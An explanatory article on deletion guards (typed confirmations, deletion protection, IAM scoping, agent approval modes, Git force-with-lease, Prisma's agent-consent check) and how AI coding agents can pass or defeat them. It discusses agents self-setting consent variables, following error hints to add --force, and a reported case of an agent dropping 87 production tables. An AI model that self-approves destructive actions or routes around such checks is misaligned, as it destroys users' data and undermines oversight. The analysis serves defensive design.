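# Type-to-confirm prompts and deletion protection in cloud and developer tools used by AI agents

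## How a deletion request reaches the service

Cloud services and developer tools let a user destroy a database, a storage volume or a code repository with a single request. Two main kinds of guard protect against accidental deletion. A typed confirmation, or type-to-confirm prompt, accepts a deletion only after the user enters the resource's name or a set phrase. Deletion protection is a setting that the service stores with a resource, and the service rejects requests to delete that resource until someone turns the setting off.

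Type-to-confirm prompts and deletion protection are both older than coding agents, which are language models run in a loop to issue shell commands, file edits and API calls on a user's behalf. An API is the interface through which programs, including a vendor's own website and command-line tool, send requests to a service. An agent with a working credential can send the same deletion request as its user. Whether a guard stops that request depends largely on where the guard sits along the request's path.

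### Four routes to one deletion

In this hypothetical example, a shop keeps its production database, "orders-prod", in the Relational Database Service (RDS) of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Deletion protection is off, and one of the shop's developers has permission to delete the database.

AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* sets out the steps for the web console. The developer selects orders-prod and chooses Delete. She decides whether to take a final snapshot, from which she could later restore the data, and whether to keep the automated backups. Then she types "delete me" into a box and presses Delete. The database is untouched until that last click sends a request to AWS, because the earlier steps all happen on a page in her browser. According to advancedweb.hu's *How authentication and authorization work in AWS*, console actions generally go through the same public APIs that other programs use,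 with a few exceptions.

With a command-line tool, the developer types one command, and a program on her own machine turns it into an API request. For RDS, the command needs the name of the database and either a name for the final snapshot or an explicit instruction to skip it. The snapshot choice is a parameter of the API operation and appears in both the console and the command. AWS lists the phrase "delete me" only in the console steps, so it is part of the web page rather than the request. With some other vendors' command-line tools, the local program shows its own prompt when the developer enters the command.

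With an infrastructure-as-code tool, such as Terraform or Pulumi, a team lists the resources it wants in files, and the tool changes the existing resources to match. The developer deletes orders-prod by removing its entry and applying the change, or by running the tool's destroy command. A line in the configuration file can make the tool stop with an error before it deletes anything. The tool reads that line on the machine where it runs, such as a laptop or build server. If nothing stops it, the tool calls the service's API like any other client.

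The last route is a direct API call, which any program that can make a web request can send. AWS's sample request for deleting a database is a single web address containing the action's name, the database's name and a signature made with the caller's key. The request doesn't pass through a web page, vendor's tool or configuration file that could stop it.

| Route | Browser code | Local program | Configuration file | The service |
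|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web console | Requires "delete me" | None | None | Credential, permissions, deletion protection |
| Command-line tool | None | Checks the command's form; some tools prompt | None | The same |
| Infrastructure-as-code tool | None | Works out the changes; may prompt | May forbid the deletion | The same |
| Direct API call | None | None | None | The same |

The last column is the same in every row. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, a request made through the console, the command line or the API goes to AWS, which first authenticates the caller (establishes who it is) and then works through several steps to allow or deny the request. RDS also checks for deletion protection, and would have refused all four requests if it had been on.

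### Credentials, scope and roles

A credential is a token, key or role that identifies the caller to a service and determines what the caller may do. At AWS, a person signs in to the console with an account ID or alias, a username and a password. According to AWS, programs, including the command-line tool, use either a long-term pair of keys or temporary credentials that they get by assuming a role. In AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, a role is an identity with specific permissions. A developer might work all day under an ordinary identity and switch to a production role for ten minutes to fix something.

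A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers. AWS derives scope from policies, which are documents that an administrator attaches to an identity or a resource. A policy on the developer's role might let her read every database but delete only the test ones. Within one account, AWS combines the permissions from identity and resource policies, but an explicit deny in either overrides any allow.

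Other services offer coarser scopes. Railway, a hosting company, issues three types of token, listed from broad to narrow in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. An account token reaches everything in every workspace the user belongs to, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be limited to a single environment within it, such as staging. Railway also supports OAuth, which lets a user grant an outside application particular permissions. If the shop hosted its database on Railway and a script's owner gave the script an account token, the script could delete production even if it only needed access to staging.

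None of this shows the service what kind of caller is using the credential. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's API has always run the operation that an authenticated caller requests. It handles a command typed by a person the same way as a request from a scheduled build job or an agent. AWS has a similar limitation when a coding agent runs on a developer's machine. The agent takes its credentials from the local environment, often the same ones the developer uses, and ordinary policies cannot distinguish between the two. AWS points out that if the developer is allowed to delete an object from storage, an agent with her credentials is too.

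According to AWS, companies give developers broad permissions because they trust them to recognise a production resource and think before deleting it. An agent inherits those permissions without that judgement, and it can make thousands of API calls in seconds. AWS therefore advises customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it holds, regardless of its intended task.

AWS provides a partial exception. Agents often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a model, and AWS runs some MCP servers itself. These servers act with the caller's own credentials, but they add a marker to each request to show that it came through the server. Callers cannot forge the marker. A policy can then deny deletion to marked requests and leave the developer's own requests alone. But most coding agents also have a shell, a limit AWS documents.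 If the agent runs the ordinary AWS command there, the request goes straight to the service with the developer's credential and no marker, so a policy that relies on the marker alone won't block the deletion.

For the unmarked path AWS falls back on scope. An administrator can create a separate, narrower role for agents and put a permission boundary on it, which is a cap on what the role can ever allow. Someone who writes the agent's code can narrow things further with a session policy, a restriction that applies to one set of temporary credentials. The permissions that remain are those on which all the layers agree:

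effective permissions = role's policies ∩ permission boundary ∩ session policy

A role that may read and delete can only read when it is used with a read-only session policy. These layers never add a permission. They depend on the agent using the role meant for it. If the developer has the agent use her own role, a boundary on that role restricts her as much as the agent.

### The agent's loop and its approval modes

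A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary program that runs what the model proposes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a shell command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and a single user request may lead to hundreds of tool calls.

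Suppose the developer asks an agent to clear out databases that nobody uses. The model proposes a command that lists them, and the harness runs it and returns the list as text. The model then proposes deleting orders-prod. If the service refuses, the refusal also comes back as text, and the model may stop and report it or propose a different command. An error message doesn't by itself end the loop, so a guard that relies on making the operator pause may offer less protection than one that withholds something the operator needs.

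What can interrupt the loop from inside is the harness. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, describe a spectrum of approval modes that runs from confirmation of every action, through automatic approval of low-risk edits, to fully autonomous execution. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives six settings for its agent, Claude Code:

- In Manual mode only reads run without a prompt, so the command that deletes orders-prod would wait for the developer's answer.
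- The mode for accepting edits adds file changes and common filesystem commands within the working directory. The database command would still wait.
- Plan mode is for research. The agent explores and proposes, and in most sessions it cannot edit source files until the user approves its plan.
- In auto mode a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.
- A mode for locked-down scripts denies whatever the user has not approved in advance.
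- The bypass mode runs nearly everything at once, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

Auto mode matters most because interactive terminal sessions start in it by default in current versions. Anthropic states that the classifier blocks the destroy commands of Terraform, Pulumi and two similar tools by default. It also blocks the agent from tearing down a resource that holds data if the agent did not create the resource in that session and the user did not name it. A user can override many of these blocks by naming both the action and its target. Anthropic warns that the mode does not guarantee safety and recommends against using it in place of review for sensitive operations.

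Codex uses a sandbox to limit what commands can reach and an approval policy to determine when it must stop and ask for approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines three common policies: ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when a command needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. Local sessions start with network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, so a command that calls RDS has to go through approval. With the policy set to "never" and the network still off, the harness would not prompt and the request would not leave the machine. Full access removes both the sandbox and the approval requirement. Between these settings, OpenAI offers a reviewer agent that can answer approval requests for the user and that denies actions it rates as critical risks.

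A practical reason for the move away from asking a person each time is that users approve most permission prompts. In Claude Code they approve 93%, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Ji and colleagues. Those approvals were not necessarily wrong, since most commands an agent proposes may well be harmless, but the figure suggests that prompting for every action is an unreliable way to catch the rare bad one.

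All of these controls act on the user's side of the connection. Claude Code enforces its permission rules in the program, not the model, so nothing the model writes can override them. RDS receives no information about these controls, so it cannot distinguish a request that the developer read and approved from one that nobody reviewed.

### Three questions for a guard

Deletion guards differ in where the check runs, what the caller must supply to pass it, and whether that particular caller can supply it without help.

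If the RDS console required the database's name, such as "orders-prod", instead of "delete me", as many consoles do, the check would run in the browser and would not cover the other three routes. Any caller could also supply the name. AWS already requires it in every deletion request, and the AWS command-line tool can list the names in an account. An agent operating the console through a browser could copy the name from the page. The prompt is useful because it makes a person look at the name before typing it.

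Suppose the shop leaves the console as it is and adds an explicit deny on deleting orders-prod to the agent's role. The service checks this during authorization, so it applies to requests from all four routes. To pass the check, the caller needs a credential whose policies allow the deletion and do not deny it. Rephrasing the command or rerunning the loop does not change the result.

Whether the agent can supply such a credential alone depends on its other permissions and the keys it can reach. If its role cannot change policies or assume a wider role, and it cannot reach a stronger key on the same machine, the deletion needs separate authority, meaning a permission or approval that the caller's own credential neither includes nor can obtain. An administrator's role, however, may allow the agent to edit the policy that contains the deny. The third question therefore has to be answered separately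 for each credential an agent might use, even when the guard is the same.

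## Dialogs that ask for the resource's name

GitHub, a service that hosts code repositories, makes users type a repository's name before they can delete it on the website. Suppose the shop's developer wants to delete "shop/old-checkout", which holds an abandoned version of the payment page. She must be an owner of the shop's organisation account or have admin permissions for the repository, and an organisation or enterprise policy can still prevent her from deleting it. GitHub's *Deleting a repository* gives the steps:

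1. She opens the repository's settings, scrolls down to a section called "Danger Zone" and clicks "Delete this repository".
2. She clicks "I want to delete this repository".
3. She reads the warnings and clicks "I have read and understand these effects".
4. She types the repository's name into a text box.
5. She clicks "Delete this repository".

GitHub asked users to type the repository's name before it added some of the clicks that now surround that step. In earlier instructions for GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run themselves, GitHub told users to read the warnings, type the name and click one button, "I understand the consequences". The warnings matter because deletion can affect more than the repository itself. Deleting a private repository, for example, also deletes all of its forks, the copies made from it.

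The browser does at least part of the comparison between the typed text and the repository's name. *GitHub Repo Delete Name Copy* (NullDev, 2023) provides a short browser script that fills in the name for the user, which works because the page already contains the expected text. GitHub's instructions don't mention a second comparison on the server.

According to a Linux Handbook tutorial, GitHub may also ask for the user's password or a two-factor code, such as one from a phone app, after the last click and before the deletion goes ahead. GitHub's own list of steps doesn't include this step, so it may not happen every time.

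### Names and fixed phrases

The RDS console asks for the same phrase, "delete me", for every database, so a developer who has deleted a few can type it without looking at which one she selected. The phrase shows that she means to delete something, but typing the resource's name also ties her answer to one particular resource, and she has to look at the name or remember it.

Asking for a resource's name only works if the prompt asks for the right name. DigitalOcean, a cloud hosting company, offers a registry for container images, which are packaged applications. A registry contains repositories, and each of those contains images. In *Require entering name of repository before deleting, not registry*, Versteegh complained to the company that its dialog for deleting a repository asked for the registry's name. He found this "scary and confusing" because it implied that he was about to destroy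 the whole registry.

Besides possibly frightening users who have made no mistake, that prompt also can't catch a user who has picked the wrong repository. Say the shop has a registry called "shop" with two repositories, "web" and "payments". The developer wants to delete "web" but has opened "payments" by mistake. The dialog asks for "shop", and she types it, which would be correct for either repository.

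### Why a dialog makes people type

GitHub says it asks users to type the name to verify that they are deleting the correct repository. Linux Handbook gives a slightly different reason, that typing takes some attention and gives the user time to think.

Both reasons assume that people often confirm things out of habit. When someone repeats an action in a stable setting, such as a dialog with an OK button in the same place every time, the setting begins to trigger the action. According to *Making & Breaking Interface Habits*, the person then responds without analysing the context first. This saves effort and usually does no harm. A name prompt disrupts the habit because a click alone no longer works and the right answer changes from one resource to the next.

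However, typing a name can also become a habit if name prompts appear everywhere. *Delete*, a page in GitHub's Primer design guidelines, advises designers to match the amount of friction to the blast radius, meaning how much a mistaken action would affect and how lasting the effects would be. It recommends a typed confirmation for irreversible actions that affect a whole repository or organisation, a simple dialog for a single resource, and no confirmation for actions the user can reverse. Removing a label from an issue, for instance, shouldn't open a dialog, because people who see too many dialogs learn to click through without reading.

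GitHub prefers undo to confirmation wherever undo is possible, because a confirmation also interrupts the many users who meant what they did. For valuable resources that other things depend on, GitHub suggests offering a reversible "Disable" option next to permanent deletion.

### Experiments on typing and attention

Researchers have tested whether typing makes people read. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) compared several ways of drawing attention to the one line in a dialog that matters for the decision. In one version, participants had to retype that line, with pasting disabled, before they could choose the risky option. This is close to a name prompt, although none of the dialogs involved deletion. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

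In the first experiment, participants believed they were reviewing online games. One game seemed to need a Microsoft plugin, and the site showed an imitation of a Windows installation dialog. Some participants saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". In total, 2,277 people reached the dialog, spread over 12 designs. The results for the ordinary dialog and the typing version were:

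| Outcome | Ordinary dialog | Retype the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Installed from the genuine publisher | 64 of 101 (63%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |
| Installed from the fake publisher | 53 of 87 (61%) | 31 of 96 (32%) |
| Installed from the fake publisher and could not identify it afterwards | 44 of 87 (51%) | 8 of 96 (8%) |

With the ordinary dialog, people installed from the fake publisher about as often as from the genuine one. Having to type the name roughly halved the share of people who installed from the fake publisher but barely changed the share who installed from the genuine one, so the extra work alone does not explain the drop.

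But 31 people typed the fake name and installed the software anyway, and 23 of them could later pick the name out of a list. Typing had apparently got those 23 to read the name, but they still had to judge what it meant. In pilot tests, people who typed the fake name and went ahead often told the researchers that they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

A smaller experiment with a permission request was less favourable to typing. With the ordinary dialog, 41 of 81 people gave a game access to all their files, and 47 of 82 agreed to a harmless request to store a website cookie. When people had to type, 2 of 28 gave the file access and 7 of 30 allowed the cookie. Typing sharply reduced the dangerous approvals, but it also discouraged people from approving the harmless request. Typing's advantage over the ordinary dialog was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded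 people who knew what they had approved.

Participants in these two experiments saw the dialog once, but a developer who cleans up old repositories every month sees GitHub's dialog repeatedly. People respond less to something the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. To study it, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran a third experiment in which participants dismissed as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first only "Yes" worked, and a status line counted the dialogs. After 150 seconds, the line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. With the ordinary dialog, 14% of participants pressed "No" the first time they could, compared with almost three quarters with the typing version.

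Typing is slow, so people in that group had seen far fewer dialogs when the line changed. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, Bravo-Lillo's 2014 dissertation, reports a median of 6, against 54 for the ordinary dialog. Some of typing's advantage in this comparison could have come from seeing fewer dialogs.

In 2014 the team fixed this. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?*, repeated the experiment with set numbers of dialogs before the change, and 2,567 people finished it. The percentages below come from the counts in Bravo-Lillo's dissertation and show how many participants pressed "No" at the first opportunity:

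| Version | After 1 dialog | After 3 | After 20 | Median time on the last of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 47% | 40% | 21% | 1.2 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 51% | 46% | 14% | 1.0 seconds |
| Animation and a forced delay | 83% | 80% | 60% | 6.8 seconds |
| Swipe the mouse across the text | 58% | 54% | 55% | 3.9 seconds |
| Retype the text | 71% | 76% | 87% | 12.9 seconds |

Highlighting the text lost its effect as people got used to it. The forced delay also became less effective, but it did better than the ordinary dialog throughout. Typing was the only version where clearly more people noticed the change after 20 dialogs than after one. It was also by far the slowest, even after practice.

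These results are good evidence that retyping a line makes people read it, but weaker evidence about deletion dialogs. The participants had nothing to lose, they knew that dismissing dialogs was the task, and the session took about ten minutes. The line they had to notice was an instruction that looked quite different from the earlier counts, whereas a developer who has opened the wrong repository sees a plausible name in the usual place.

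*Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) reran the ordinary and swiping versions with new participants but left out typing, which participants in the earlier work had widely found annoying. The share of swipers who noticed the change fell from 55% after one dialog to 37% after 20, whereas in the original study it had hardly moved. Swiping still beat the ordinary dialog, but its resistance to habituation looks less certain, and typing relies on the same basic idea.

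Busse and colleagues then ran a study with 1,236 participants in which some earned a small bonus for each correct answer and lost all of it if they accepted a message from an unknown sender. Their share of wrong answers was 12 to 14 percentage points lower than that of participants without a bonus. People may therefore take more care over a real deletion than over a dialog in an experiment, though they still make expensive mistakes.

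### How HTTPie lost its stars

HTTPie is an open-source tool for sending web requests from the command line. By 2022 its GitHub repository had about 54,000 stars, which users add to bookmark projects they like. Then its creator accidentally made the repository private. GitHub permanently removes a repository's stars and watchers when it becomes private, so HTTPie lost a following that had taken ten years to build.

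The creator knew about this rule, but according to HTTPie's *How we lost 54k GitHub stars*, he thought he was in a different repository, an empty one with no stars. He had just hidden the profile page on his personal account by making "jkbrzt/jkbrzt" private, and he wanted to hide the HTTPie organisation's empty profile page too. GitHub stores a person's profile page in a repository with the same name as the account, but an organisation's in one called ".github". He missed the difference and repeated the steps on the project's main repository. He wrote that his brain had "switched to auto-pilot mode".

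GitHub showed him a confirmation box warning that he would permanently lose all stars and watchers. The warning didn't worry him because he believed there were none to lose. He doesn't mention typing a name in his post, but GitHub probably required it. The browser extension *GitHub Confirm It* lists changing a repository's visibility among the actions for which GitHub asks the user to type the account and repository name.

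If he did type it, the name may have made things worse. In a copy of the post on DEV Community, HTTPie gives the repository's name as "httpie/httpie", which follows the same pattern as "jkbrzt/jkbrzt", so it is what he would have expected to see. Typing a name can catch someone who expects a different one, but it is much less useful to someone who expects that name and is mistaken about what it refers to.

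The creator complained that the box looked the same for an empty repository as for one with 55,000 stars and watchers. He argued that it should have shown the number, which would have made him stop. His argument fits with a study described in BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), in which people tuned out warnings as they saw more of them, and slight changes in appearance helped them pay attention. HTTPie later reported that GitHub had improved the dialog shortly after the post came out.

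Qovery, a software company, also lost its GitHub stars, but its team had chosen the right repository. *We lost 3800 stars on Github in 1 click* (Philogene, 2021) explains that a colleague made the company's repository private on purpose after someone had leaked a key in the code. The team then discovered that the stars and forks were gone. Typing the repository's name would not have prevented the loss, because they would have typed the correct one. They needed a clear statement of what the change would destroy.

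HTTPie's story led someone to propose a change to Gitea, an open-source alternative to GitHub. They argued that making people type a name to delete an empty test repository teaches them to get past the prompt without thinking. The new prompt would show how many issues, stars and releases the user is about to lose, and would ask for the name only if there are any. Gitea's maintainers accepted the idea.

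Other users have automated the typing. NullDev's script fills in GitHub's deletion prompt, as does so1ve's earlier *Github delete repository* (2022). *GitHub Confirm It* calls typing the name "tedious" and offers to do it with a single click. Linux Handbook tells readers that they can't paste the name and have to type it, but these tools enter it for them. Anyone who uses one can confirm without reading the name, so the benefit that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues measured is probably lost, because their experiments worked by giving participants no way to avoid reading the text.

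### What is left for an agent

These scripts and extensions get past the name prompt without understanding what they are deleting. An agent that controls a browser can do the same, and it usually won't need to read the name from the page. The name will already be in the model's context if the user has mentioned the repository or the agent has just listed the shop's repositories.

The prompt helps a person who might otherwise click without reading the name. An agent has already used the name to choose its target, so copying it into a box gives it no new information. Twelve seconds of typing is a nuisance to a developer who has 30 repositories to delete, but the time hardly matters to an agent.

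The more likely problem is that the agent chooses the wrong repository. Suppose the developer asks it to delete "the old checkout repo", and it settles on "shop/checkout", which is the live one. The dialog asks for the repository's name, and the agent types it. Like HTTPie's creator, it correctly enters the name of the wrong repository. The prompt compares the typed name with the name of the repository the agent has already chosen, so the two will always match.

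The name would be a better check if it came from someone other than the agent. If the developer had to type the name of the repository she wanted to delete before seeing the agent's choice, the mismatch between "shop/old-checkout" and "shop/checkout" would reveal the mistake. Claude Code's auto mode applies a similar test when its classifier considers whether the user named the resource.

The password or two-factor code, unlike the rest of what GitHub's dialog requires, is not on the page. An agent working in the developer's signed-in browser could complete every other step and still have to ask her for a code from her phone. The code would then be a form of separate authority, at least while the agent can't access her phone or wherever else she keeps her codes. A password is less certain to stop the agent if the browser has saved it and can fill it in.

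Most agents have little reason to use the website. As with the RDS console, a request sent to the API skips the dialog and the follow-up prompt for a password or code. GitHub then checks only whether the agent's token allows the deletion.

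## Command-line prompts and force flags

A coding agent does most of its work in a shell, so it usually deletes things by running commands. Many command-line tools ask for confirmation before deleting, as web dialogs do. But scripts also use these tools and can't answer prompts, so designers usually provide an option that answers in advance or overrides the tool's refusal. These options are called force flags, and anyone who can run the command can add one.

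### How a tool decides whether to ask

A program receives typed input through a channel called standard input. This channel connects to the keyboard when the shop's developer runs a command in a terminal window, but usually to a file, another program or nothing when a script runs the same command. Before deciding whether to prompt, a tool can check whether standard input is connected to an interactive terminal, which programmers call a TTY, short for teletypewriter.

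clig.dev's *Command Line Interface Guidelines*, a guide for people who design such tools, recommends roughly this order:

1. If the user has already given the answer as a flag, the tool uses it and doesn't ask.
2. If there is no flag and standard input is a terminal, the tool prompts.
3. If there is no flag and no terminal, the tool stops with an error that names the flag to pass.

The guide also recommends a `--no-input` flag, which turns off prompts even in a terminal. Not every tool follows the guide. When there is no terminal, some may go ahead without asking or wait for an answer that never comes.

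clig.dev considers the terminal check a fairly reliable way to recognise a script. It doesn't establish whether a person is there, though. If an agent's harness runs commands in the background and collects their output, the tool will treat the agent as a script. If the harness provides a terminal, the tool will prompt, and the agent can type "y" as easily as the developer can.

Scripts need a way to answer prompts in advance because they often run when nobody is around. Suppose the shop has a job that deletes old test databases at 3 a.m. With a compulsory prompt, the job would fail or hang every night. clig.dev therefore tells designers never to require a prompt. Laravel, which makes a framework for building websites, also has a hosting service where users can run commands from a web panel. The panel cannot pass on an answer, so a command that prompts before changing a production database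 fails. Laravel tells users who accept the risk to add `--force`.

### What each flag gives up

Like GitHub's design guidelines, clig.dev matches the amount of confirmation to the danger. It distinguishes three levels:

- **Mild:** a small local change, such as deleting one file. A prompt is optional, and a command called "delete" probably doesn't need one.
- **Moderate:** deleting a directory or a remote resource, or making a bulk change that is hard to undo. The tool should usually prompt, and its designers should consider offering a dry run, which shows what would happen without changing anything.
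- **Severe:** deleting something complex, such as a whole remote application or server. The tool should be hard to confirm by accident, so it might ask for the resource's name.

The guide also warns about non-obvious deletions. If changing a number in a configuration file from 10 to 1 would delete nine servers, the tool should treat that edit as severe.

The flags that skip these prompts differ in how much protection they remove. Flags such as `--yes` and Terraform's `-auto-approve` skip only the confirmation question. Any other check the tool makes, such as whether a database has active users, still runs and can stop the deletion.

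A `--force` flag may remove safety checks as well as the prompt. In Google's *CLI Guidelines* for ChromiumOS developers, `--yes` skips prompts, while `--force` bypasses any safety checks. The guidelines recommend that the help text explain the consequences of `--force` because they can include data loss. Other tools use the names less strictly. Laravel's `--force`, for example, skips a warning about production, which would call for `--yes` under Google's guidelines. An agent that has learned from one tool that `--force` only skips a prompt could do much more damage with another.

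A third kind of flag requires the caller to name the target. For severe deletions, clig.dev suggests accepting something like `--confirm="name-of-thing"`, so that a script can also confirm by name. An agent can supply the name too, but the flag can still catch some mistakes. Suppose a script passes `--confirm="orders-test"`, and the tool reads the database address from a settings file. If someone has changed that file to point to orders-prod, the names don't match and the tool stops. A plain `--yes` would have let the tool delete orders-prod.

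As with a web dialog, the name and the target will always match if an agent takes both from the same place, here the settings file.

### Forcing a push in Git

Git, the version-control program behind GitHub, has two force flags, only one of which runs a check. Developers save their work in Git as a series of commits, each building on an earlier one. A branch is a named line of commits, and pushing sends a branch from the developer's machine to a server.

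Git normally refuses a push unless the new commits build on the one at the end of the server's branch. Otherwise the push would remove commits from the branch. Suppose the shop's branch "new-checkout" ends at commit B on the server. The developer finds a mistake in B and replaces it on her machine with a corrected version, B2. Before she pushes, a colleague adds commit C on top of B and pushes it:

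- The server has A, B, C.
- The developer has A, B2.

If she runs an ordinary `git push`, Git rejects it because B2 doesn't build on C. Git would also have rejected it if her colleague had done nothing, since B2 doesn't build on B either. Anyone who rewrites commits that are already on the server has to override this rule, even when no one else's work is at risk, so she can't tell from the refusal that anything unusual has happened.

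With `git push --force`, she doesn't have to state what she expects to find on the server. Git replaces the branch there with her version, A and B2, which removes her colleague's commit, C. He probably still has C on his own machine, but he may not know that he needs to push it again.

`git push --force-with-lease` replaces a branch on the server only if it still ends at the commit recorded on the developer's machine. This record, called a remote-tracking branch, shows where the server's branch ended when Git last updated the record. If a developer's record shows commit B but a colleague has since pushed commit C, the push fails and the colleague's work survives. If the colleague hadn't pushed anything, the push would have gone through.

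The lease has a weakness that Git's manual describes in detail. Many editors run `git fetch` in the background, which downloads new commits and updates the remote-tracking branch without changing the developer's own work. McCutchen (2017) pointed out in *Tools that do an automatic fetch defeat "git push --force-with-lease"* that Visual Studio Code did this every three minutes by default. After such a fetch, the developer's remote-tracking branch would point to C, even if she had never looked at it. Because the branch on the server would also be at C, the lease check would pass and she could overwrite it.

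The manual offers two stricter versions. She can name the expected commit herself, or she can add `--force-if-includes`, which also checks that her own branch has at some point included the newest commit her machine knows about. The table compares what happens to C in this example:

| Command | Expected on the server | No background fetch | After a background fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git push` | A commit that B2 builds on | Refused | Refused |
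| `--force` | Anything | C lost | C lost |
| `--force-with-lease` | The recorded commit | Refused | C lost |
| `--force-with-lease --force-if-includes` | The recorded commit, already included in her work | Refused | Refused |
| `--force-with-lease=new-checkout:B` | B | Refused | Refused |

Atlassian, which runs a rival code-hosting service, suggests preparing for the last of these by bookmarking the latest commit on the server's branch before starting to rewrite. Fetching doesn't move the bookmark, so the developer can use it later as the expected commit.

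An agent could run into the fetch problem without an editor. If Git refuses its push, a sensible next step is to fetch the server's commits, including C, and see what changed. If the agent then pushes with plain `--force-with-lease` without including C in its work, it overwrites C. Specifying the expected commit in the option avoids this if the agent names the commit it started from, not the one it has just fetched.

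The lease still protects against a mistake that a prompt could easily miss. The developer would say yes to the prompt "Overwrite new-checkout?" because she wants to overwrite it. The lease checks whether the branch on the server is in the state she assumes. It works the same way for an agent, but neither of them has to use it. `--force` disables the lease's check along with the normal rule, although it can't make a server accept a push that the server's own settings forbid. The normal rule covers only changes to a branch, so Git lets a user delete a whole branch on the server without any force flag, unless settings or hooks there forbid it.

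### Prisma's reset prompt

Prisma is a toolkit for working with databases from TypeScript code. Users describe the database's structure, or schema, in a file. They change the schema through migrations, which are files of SQL commands for tasks such as adding a column or removing a table.

According to Prisma's *reset* documentation, the command `prisma migrate reset` drops the database or schema, creates another with the same name, applies all the migrations to rebuild its structure, and runs any scripts that fill in starting data. Prisma intends the command only for development, where developers often want a fresh start.

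Earlier versions also offered a reset when a migration didn't match the database, perhaps because someone had changed a table by hand. The release notes copied into GitHub's *feat(deps): bump @prisma/instrumentation from 6.4.1 to 6.5.0* (2025) show the old prompt. It gave the schema name and server address, warned "All data will be lost" and asked for "y" or "N", with "no" as the default. A careful reader could have recognised a production address, but the prompt appeared while the user was trying to do something else, and it presented the reset as necessary.

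When a command had no terminal, the error message included the flag that would let it proceed. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, quotes two such messages, one recommending `--force` to run without user interaction and the other `--accept-data-loss` to ignore warnings about lost data. Both follow the usual advice for command-line tools. Someone writing a script would read the message once, decide whether the flag was safe, and add it if so.

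An agent gets the same message in the middle of its loop, as a suggestion for its next command. Madden, who writes for Prisma, argues that an agent follows the error message's instructions because it is trying to make the command succeed. He gives no figures for how often this happens.

Prisma stopped offering to reset databases in version 6.5, released in March 2025, so users who wanted a reset had to run the command themselves. A stray "y" could no longer erase a database in the middle of another task, but a user could still run the reset command on the wrong database.

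In *URGENT*, a June 2025 post on Prisma's Discord server, Bila (2025) asked for help after mistakenly resetting a production database. Bila had tried to create a migration and got warnings that the database no longer matched the project's history. According to the post, Prisma suggested a reset and warned that all data would be lost. Bila went ahead, thinking this was safe for development. The database held more than 180 research protocols from six months of work. The post doesn't give Prisma's version number, so it's unclear whether the change in 6.5 had reached this project. Bila saw an accurate warning but misunderstood which data it referred to, much as HTTPie's creator did.

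### Asking the agent to get consent

In August 2025, Prisma added a check for AI agents to `prisma migrate reset`, according to *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* (2025). The command detects whether it was started by one of several popular agents, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit. If so, it does not run until the user agrees.

docs.rs' *is-ai-agent 0.5.0* documents a separate library that does this kind of detection, and Prisma's own method may differ in detail. The library reads environment variables, which are named values that one program passes to the programs it starts. Some agents' harnesses set a variable that identifies them. The library compares the value with a list of 30 known agents and then looks for variables that only particular agents use.

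This approach works only if the agent's harness identifies the agent and the tool's developers know about it. Prisma added detection of OpenAI's Codex in version 6.17, two minor versions after the check first appeared. Before that, the check presumably let Codex through as if it were a person or an ordinary script.

When Prisma does detect an agent, it returns an error written for the model, which Sundarani (2026) describes in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database*. The error names the detected agent and instructs it to stop, explain to the user what it was about to do and why the action is irreversible, and wait for explicit consent. Prisma also expects the agent to find out whether the database is for development or production. Once the user agrees, the agent records the consent in an environment variable and runs the command again.

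Madden's argument about error messages supports Prisma's approach. If agents tend to follow the text of an error, a message that tells them to stop and ask should be safer than one that recommends `--force`. The user also gets an explanation, which a bare "Are you sure?" doesn't provide.

But Prisma has no access to the conversation between the agent and its user. It can check only the variable, which the agent sets. The check therefore depends on the agent to describe the database correctly when it asks for consent and to report the user's answer honestly. Because the agent can supply the consent without the user, it isn't separate authorization in the way a code from the developer's phone would be.

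To cover this gap, Sundarani recommends adding an instruction to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that many coding agents read. The instruction is to show Prisma's message to the user and "never self-approve it". Sundarani acknowledges that such a file is prose and doesn't enforce anything. A harness that asks the user to approve each command would also show the second attempt, which gives the user another chance to notice it.

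The check also covers only Prisma's own destructive commands. According to Sundarani, it doesn't stop an agent that connects to the database with another program and deletes tables in SQL. For that case, Sundarani recommends keeping production credentials away from agents and giving them disposable databases for risky work.

### Databases lost to schema commands

A reset is meant to destroy data, but other schema commands can destroy it as a side effect. `prisma db push` changes a database to match the schema file, without a migration. If a developer has removed a "phone" column from the file, the command can remove that column from the database, along with every customer's number.

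Madden reports that an agent dropped 87 tables after a user asked for a change to one schema field. By his account, the project's settings file pointed to production and the tool didn't check for this. He cites an issue in Claude Code's public tracker, so the story appears to rest on a user's report. He also lists `drizzle-kit push --force`, from a competing toolkit, as a command that can delete data this way, but he doesn't cite a case where it did. His article promotes Prisma 8, a newer version with no reset command, and Prisma benefits if readers blame older tools.

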